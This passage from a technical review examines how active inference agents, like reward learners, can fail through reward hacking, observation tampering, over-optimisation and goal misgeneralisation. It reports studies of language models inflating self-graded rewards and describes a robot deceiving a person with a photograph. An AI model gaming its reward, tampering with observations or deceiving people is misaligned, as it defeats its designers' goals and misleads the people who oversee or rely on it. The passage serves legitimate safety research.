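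A designer who wants true matching therefore has to set the total probability of each kind of failure to the rate they would tolerate. If they would tolerate a broken cup one time in a million, the log preference for a broken cup should be about 13.8 nats below that for success, which has a probability close to one. A reward-maximiser with the same gap in its reward would also be careful with cups. Either agent could still score well by tampering with its camera.

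## Reward-learning problems that recur across the cases

A log preference acts as a reward, so active inference agents should be open to four failures well known from research on learned rewards, although the evidence for each is uneven. An agent can get exactly the observation its target favours from a photograph held in front of the camera. It can satisfy a proxy in a way nobody intended. It can search until it finds inputs for which its learned goal is wrong. It can also learn a goal that fits all its training data but differs from the intended goal elsewhere.

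### Satisfying the proxy

**Reward hacking** means scoring well on the stated goal in a way that defeats its purpose. The goal usually measures only part of what the designer cares about, and the agent neglects the rest.

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) argues that reward hacking is unavoidable when an evaluation covers fewer qualities than the true objective contains. The argument comes from economics, where workers shift their effort from tasks that are hard to measure to ones that are easy to measure. It also applies to $P^*$, since a 64 by 64 image supplies 4,096 measurements but none records how hard a gripper squeezed the cup. "Unavoidable" is too strong, though, because the problem arises only when the measured and unmeasured qualities compete. If the quickest path to the bin also avoids the plant, leaving the plant out of the goal does no harm.

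*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) shows how reward learning can be harmed when a demonstrator neglects a relevant feature. In its experiment, a simulated robot arm learns a reward from ten demonstrations by a simulated person who ignores one or two relevant features, such as how close the arm comes to a bystander. The robot then asks the person to choose between pairs of movements. One version of the robot keeps everything it inferred from the demonstrations, while another discards what it inferred about the neglected features and starts afresh on those. The researchers used the true reward to score the 20 movements, out of about 10,000, that each learned reward ranked highest.

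After five questions, the version that started afresh scored 13.0% higher on average than the other. The largest gap was 30.8%, after four questions, when the person had ignored both the distance to the bystander and whether the utensil pointed at them. The other version's top choices suited the learned reward but gave the person less of what they wanted.

Active inference agents have shown the same problem. In the clearest case, the agent that Champion and colleagues trained on the sorting task kept moving the shape down because this made its predictions easy. It hacked the epistemic term rather than the preference distribution. Sakib and colleagues tested related planners that score distance to a goal image, and these favoured matching the arm's pose over moving the object.

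The risk term in active inference favours hacked outcomes because they have a high probability under the target. Some active inference researchers nevertheless expect the framework to resist reward hacking. Wen (2025), in *A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference*, contrasts it with reward maximisation and describes the drive to minimise surprise as a natural form of risk aversion. Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues (2024), in *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents*, add that the risk term steers agents away from outcomes with a low probability under the target, but this helps only with outcomes the target marks as bad.

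They also expect epistemic value to help, since an uncertain assistant might ask clarifying questions before acting. Whether it would ask depends on what its model contains. The usual epistemic value, $I(s;o)$, measures information about the state of the world and doesn't include what the designer wants, $w$, so an ordinary active inference agent can explore a room thoroughly and still not know that the plant matters. The agent can learn about $w$ only from something that depends on it, such as a person's answer. Adding a term $I(w;o)$ would therefore not make it study the bin or the plant more closely, because neither changes with the designer's wishes.

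Wen proposes a different safeguard, writing beliefs and preferences in ordinary language so that people can read them. In his example, an agent that solves visual puzzles prefers simple solutions that satisfy all the test cases. A program that merely stores the answers would satisfy the test cases, so the safeguard depends on how the agent interprets "simple". Wen acknowledges that his predictions are hypothetical, and that a language model may learn to produce safe-sounding statements unconnected to its behaviour.

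### A picture in front of the camera

In **observation tampering**, the agent produces the preferred observation without bringing about the state that observation is supposed to indicate. When the observation is a reward signal, researchers usually call this wireheading. *AIXIjs* (2017) includes a grid world with a tile that lets the agent replace every reward it receives with about $10^{16}$. A discrete preference distribution rules out a reward that large, because a log probability cannot exceed zero, but tampering can still be the best action.

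Africa and Ting (2025) prove in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* that tampering earns more than honest work when rewards depend only on observations. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, tampering always earns 1, and honest work earns at most $r_{\text{task}} < 1$ on average. Whichever the agent chooses now, the most it can earn at each later step is 1, which it can get by tampering. Tampering now is therefore ahead by at least $1 - r_{\text{task}}$. The result holds for any discount factor, but it assumes that tampering is always available and never fails.

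Experiments tested the prediction on two language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each model answered a question and then graded its own answer. In one condition the grade was the reward, and in another the model still graded itself but the reward came from an outside measure. When Llama-3.1-8B set its own reward on a summarisation task, the reward rose to about 0.95 while accuracy stayed near 0.05. With outside rewards and no self-grading, reward and accuracy were both about 0.20.

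Part of the gap between the models' self-assigned grades and their accuracy was ordinary overconfidence. On summaries, grades exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 when they set the reward and by about 0.55 when they did not, so control over the reward added about 0.37. The models could also tamper with the reward just by writing a high number, whereas a robot would have to discover that blocking its camera increases its reward.

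None of the active inference agents described in the earlier sections tampered with its sensors, so for them the problem is a consequence of the mathematics that nobody has observed. The epistemic term changes the calculation a little. Suppose that the target gives a probability of 0.99 to the image of a cup in the bin and 0.01 to anything else, and that the camera has no noise. The robot can try to move the cup, which works with probability $p$, or hold up a photograph, which always works. The photograph has an expected free energy of $-\ln 0.99$, or 0.01 nats. For moving the cup it is

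$$p\ln\frac{p}{0.99} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{0.01}$$

A pure reward-maximiser prefers holding up the photograph whenever $p$ is below 1. The active inference agent also gets credit for finding out where the cup landed, so it prefers moving the cup if $p$ is between about 0.973 and 1. A robot that drops the cup one time in twenty ($p = 0.95$) would still hold up the photograph.

A better reply is to define the target over states. A robot that knows it is holding up a photograph should still believe that the cup is on the table, so the trick brings it no closer to a target for the cup's true location. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) formalizes this distinction by separating the true reward from the observed reward and treating the distortion between them as part of the environment's state. An active inference agent could likewise represent what an unobstructed camera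 would show.

Learned latent states don't guarantee this, because the agent infers them from observations and the world model is trained to explain those observations. If the photograph stays in place, a real cup in the bin and a picture of one lead to the same future images, so the training loss doesn't push the model to represent them differently. To distinguish them, the model would need another sensor or experience of photographs being removed. A target made by encoding a goal image is especially vulnerable, since the encoder may map a photograph of success to the same features as success. The CARLA car's target ignores the world model's memory, where a record of any tampering would most naturally be stored.

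*The Explosion Afraid of Itself* claims that tampering has a drawback for the agent because it increases ambiguity, since the agent cannot easily predict what it would observe after changing its own perception. That may be true of a drastic redesign of the agent's sensors, but a still photograph reduces ambiguity because it makes the next image almost perfectly predictable.

A related problem is well known in active inference. *The dark room problem in predictive processing and active inference* describes the worry that an agent which only minimises prediction errors would sit in darkness, where nothing unexpected happens. A target that gives black images a low probability removes the incentive to stay in the dark, but it does not stop the agent from seeking a bright picture of the goal instead of the goal itself.

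Curiosity could encourage tampering. According to *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), a Bayesian agent may be unsure whether its reward depends on satisfying its operators or on the number that reaches its keyboard. It then has a reason to try to control the keyboard, because the result would settle the question. An active inference agent with a fixed target over images isn't unsure about its goal in this way, but a novelty term would still reward it for learning what happens when it covers the lens.

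Tampering can also involve a person's observations. In their roadmap, Da Costa and colleagues measure a person's well-being by the log probability that the person's own model of the world assigns to the data they receive, and harm by the negative of that quantity. If someone expects with probability 0.99 to see the stove switched off, seeing it on counts as 4.6 nats of harm. A robot that leaves the stove on and shows them an old picture of it switched off reduces the measured harm to 0.01 nats. The researchers recognise the general danger, writing that understanding others does not guarantee benevolence, that even a benevolent agent might deceive people for their own good, and that it may be necessary to limit what such agents can do until they understand people well enough.

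### When search finds the errors

A learned goal is usually most accurate near its training data. **Over-optimisation** occurs when the goal is wrong in some situations outside that data and the agent searches hard enough for a high score to reach them.

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the first problem. The researchers trained a reward model on 6,000 comparisons from three simulated robot tasks. On new comparisons from two of those tasks, it identified the better movement 87% and 89% of the time. On a fourth task that it had never seen, it was right 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. Part of that drop was due to some tasks being harder, since the model managed only 58% on the third training task. The researchers cite earlier work, including a 2023 study by Leo Gao and others, as evidence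 that optimising a learned proxy can make actual performance worse.

More search makes this more likely. Suppose that each plan's score is its real value plus an error, and that both have a standard deviation of 1 across plans.

| Plans compared | Average score of the winner | Part that is real value | Part that is error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, as in the Keio navigator | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 500, as in one round of the CARLA planner | 4.3 | 2.15 | 2.15 |

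As an agent searches more plans, the score of the highest-scoring plan overstates its real value by more. If the errors in the scores stay the same size, the plan's real value still rises with a wider search, though by less than its score suggests. A wider search does harm only when the errors grow as plans become stranger, which is common when the model was trained only on normal behaviour.

Merker and colleagues mention a 2026 position paper which found that reward models calibrated only on acceptable behaviour give too much reward to behaviour that people reject. Expert demonstrations are data of this kind. Kwon and colleagues found a version of this problem in CARLA, where a target fitted to clear roads gave higher scores to scenes with obstacles. They measured this on real scenes that no planner had selected, so the result shows that the errors exist but not whether the planner's search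 made them worse.

The best hint that a learned target can be over-optimised comes from the Keio navigator, which failed in every trial that used a more intensive search, although the goal may not have caused the failures. None of the active inference studies discussed so far gradually increased search against a learned target while tracking the true outcome, so over-optimisation of the target itself remains an inference from the mathematics.

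The most promising remedy is to make the agent uncertain about its preferences, though how much this helps depends on how the agent combines the possible targets. Suppose two targets, $P_1$ and $P_2$, are equally plausible, and a strange image has a log preference of 0 under $P_1$ and −20 under $P_2$.

| How the agent combines the targets | Log preference for the strange image |
|---|---|
| Average the probabilities | −0.7 |
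| Average the log preferences | −10 |
| Use the lower one | −20 |

Averaging the probabilities is standard Bayesian practice, and it is how the Dirichlet counts in the FrozenLake agent produced a target. It gives the least protection against images that some of the candidate targets rule out. However improbable an image is under $P_2$, averaging lowers its log-probability by at most $\ln 2$ nats from its value under $P_1$, because $P_1$ alone supplies half of the average. An agent with ten equally plausible targets would accept an image to which nine of them assign almost no probability, with a penalty of only 2.3 nats relative to the tenth.

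Using the lower score resembles *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, where the agent judges an action by the most pessimistic world model it still considers plausible. This method's drawback is excessive caution, since one badly fitted target could rule out every useful plan. It also fails if all the targets share a mistake, as the CARLA car's five prediction networks did.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *irrationality as a defense mechanism for reward hacking*, suggests another way to combine preferences. The agent would have several conflicting sets of preferences and draw one at random for each action, so that no single flawed set always guides it. The post's example is a student who would avoid a prestigious university because rejection would hurt her sense of success, but applies because she also cares what a friend thinks. Random selection limits how often the agent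 acts on a bad target, but if one of two equally likely targets favours a photograph over the real outcome, the agent will still choose the photograph about half the time. The author, who admits to being new to the active inference literature, presents the idea as a hypothesis to formalise later.

The CARLA planner has a cruder, hand-written safeguard. In lane keeping, when the squared heading error and squared distance from the lane centre add up to more than 0.3, the program reduces the weight of the learned target and raises the weight of the lane-centre penalty by up to four times. The car therefore relies less on the learned target when it strays from the expert's usual position. A centred car with an obstacle ahead would not trigger this rule.

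### A goal that fits the training data

In **goal misgeneralisation**, an agent learns a goal that matches the intended one throughout training but differs from it in new situations. This can happen even when the agent does not search for extreme scores. A common cause is **causal confusion**, in which the learner relies on a feature that accompanies success but does not cause it.

Hwang and colleagues tested this with a large cube and a small cube. The correct behaviour was always to handle the larger cube, but within each training task that cube was also always the same colour. They then swapped the colours. The table gives the share of comparisons that the reward models ranked correctly when given images.

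| Task | Ordinary model, original colours | Ordinary model, colours swapped | Model trained with reasons on four tasks, colours swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up | 83.3% | 16.7% | 96.0% |
| Push | 100% | 61.0% | 100% |
| Place | 98.0% | 46.0% | 100% |
| Pull | 100% | 5.3% | 98.0% |

A model that used only colour would reverse every judgement after the swap, so its scores before and after would add up to 100%. The scores for picking up add up to exactly 100%, and those for pulling come close. The pulling score showed no sign of a problem before the swap.

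The repaired model learned from comparisons that came with a reason, in this case "the cube is larger". Training makes the predicted choice depend more on the part of the model's representation that matches the reason, and less on the rest. Combining tasks in which the larger cube had different colours raised the score for pulling from 5.3% to 58.7%, and adding reasons raised it to 98.0%. However, a program generated the labels and reasons, and people may give vaguer or less accurate ones.

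The CARLA target is the clearest active inference example of a goal that generalises wrongly, but nobody has shown that causal confusion was responsible. Contrastive-AIF reached its target even though its goal image had the wrong background, a test that could have exposed causal confusion. However, training had already made its features insensitive to backgrounds, so swapping two objects in the scene would be a harder test. The danger of causal confusion in active inference agents is still a conjecture, although nothing in the formula for $P^*$ prevents it.

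If colour and size always go together, more data of the same kind cannot show which one matters. Targeted questions are the best remedy, because a person can settle the matter with one answer. The robot in the study by Merker and colleagues sorts features into those it learned well from the demonstrations, those it learned badly, and those that are irrelevant. It then picks the question with the highest $I(w;\text{answer})$, the expected information about the person's reward weights. This quantity has the same form as epistemic value, with the person's wishes in place of the state of the world. An active inference agent could therefore choose questions with its existing machinery, provided the designer includes the person in its model. The interactive arm described earlier did this with a simulated user.

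Twelve people tried the method of Merker and colleagues in a simulated coffee-carrying task. Targeting the questions and telling participants which feature to consider each improved the learned reward significantly, and the two together improved it by more than the sum of their separate effects. Participants found questions easier to answer when told which feature to consider, but did not feel significantly better able to express what the robot needed to learn. One was unsure how much priority to give the named feature over the others. The same problem appeared in simulations where the demonstrations had neglected only one feature. Questions that named the feature helped at first, but the results later declined because the answers contained no information about how to balance it against the rest.

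The study also told the robot which features the demonstrations had neglected, so it did not test whether the robot could identify them from real people's demonstrations. The robot can ask only about features on a list it is given. For an agent that learns its own latent features from images, somebody would first have to turn a direction in the latent space into a question that a person can understand. If the encoder has discarded the cup's colour, the agent will not ask about it.

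### Where the cases differ

Agents that still rely on a reward have a goal that people can inspect directly, such as a formula or a test for success. They are mainly vulnerable to flaws in that formula or test, and to world models that predict success where there is none. Agents with goal images or fitted targets don't need a formula or test, but their goals depend on features that people cannot easily interpret. Researchers found the flaws in the targets of the CARLA car and the latent-distance planners by using the targets to score chosen scenes, separately from the agents' behaviour. Most of the other studies include no such measurement, so their lack of reported target failures is weak evidence of safety.

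The agents also differ in how much they can interfere with their own sensors. The sorting agent can change the pixels that display its reward only by moving a shape off the screen. A robot arm could in principle block its camera, but the Keio arm chooses among 64 manoeuvres learned from a person who presumably never did so. This restriction probably does more than the preference distribution to keep the arm from blocking its camera, and the protection would weaken if the arm could invent its own movements.

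The table sets out the main cases. "Observed failure" includes failures of the world model where these misled the agent about its goal.

| Case | Source of the target | Where the agent scores it | Still depends on reward? | Observed failure | Untested failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image-sorting agent | The simulator's reward | Predicted images that display the reward | Yes | Ignored the goal until it could predict reward | Pursuing rewards that only the decoder predicts |
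| Factory controller | A formula written by the designers | Predicted observations that include the score | Yes, as a computed score | None reported; the designers replaced a formula that favoured saving no energy | Neglect of anything outside the formula, such as wear |
| Contrastive-AIF | Goal image | Learned image features | No | High scores in all four corners of the grid | Ignoring a small object that the arm must move |
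| Keio arm | Goal image | Predicted camera images | No | Chose manoeuvres that grasped nothing | Goal images that are impossible to achieve |
| Keio navigator | Goal image | Features trained to reflect location | No | Misjudged its distance from difficult goals | A printed picture of the goal view |
| FrozenLake preference learner | The agent's own experience | Counts of observed scores | No, but it observes a score | Learned to prefer the hole | The same drift with camera images |
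| Prior Preference Learning | The expert's next observation | A few numbers, such as position and speed | No, but its experts had trained on reward | Unstable learning | Standing still when consecutive images look alike |
| R-AIF | Demonstrations and the agent's own successes | Latent states | Yes | Low success on some tasks, cause not isolated | Learning from false successes |
| MYOE | Demonstrations and the agent's own successes | Rewards predicted for latent states | Yes | Complete failure in some training runs, apparently | Demonstrations of the wrong goal |
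| CARLA car | States that experts visited | 64 latent numbers | No, but it uses hand-written penalties | Preferred obstacle scenes and hit every obstacle without privileged information | Search that exploits peaks in the density |
| Car-following model | Human drivers' actions | 20 hidden states | No | Crashes caused by the learned world model | Preferences distorted by drivers' false beliefs |
| Interactive arm | A simulated user's answers | Contact with four objects | No | Often completed the task without identifying the targets | Objects that it must not touch, and real users |
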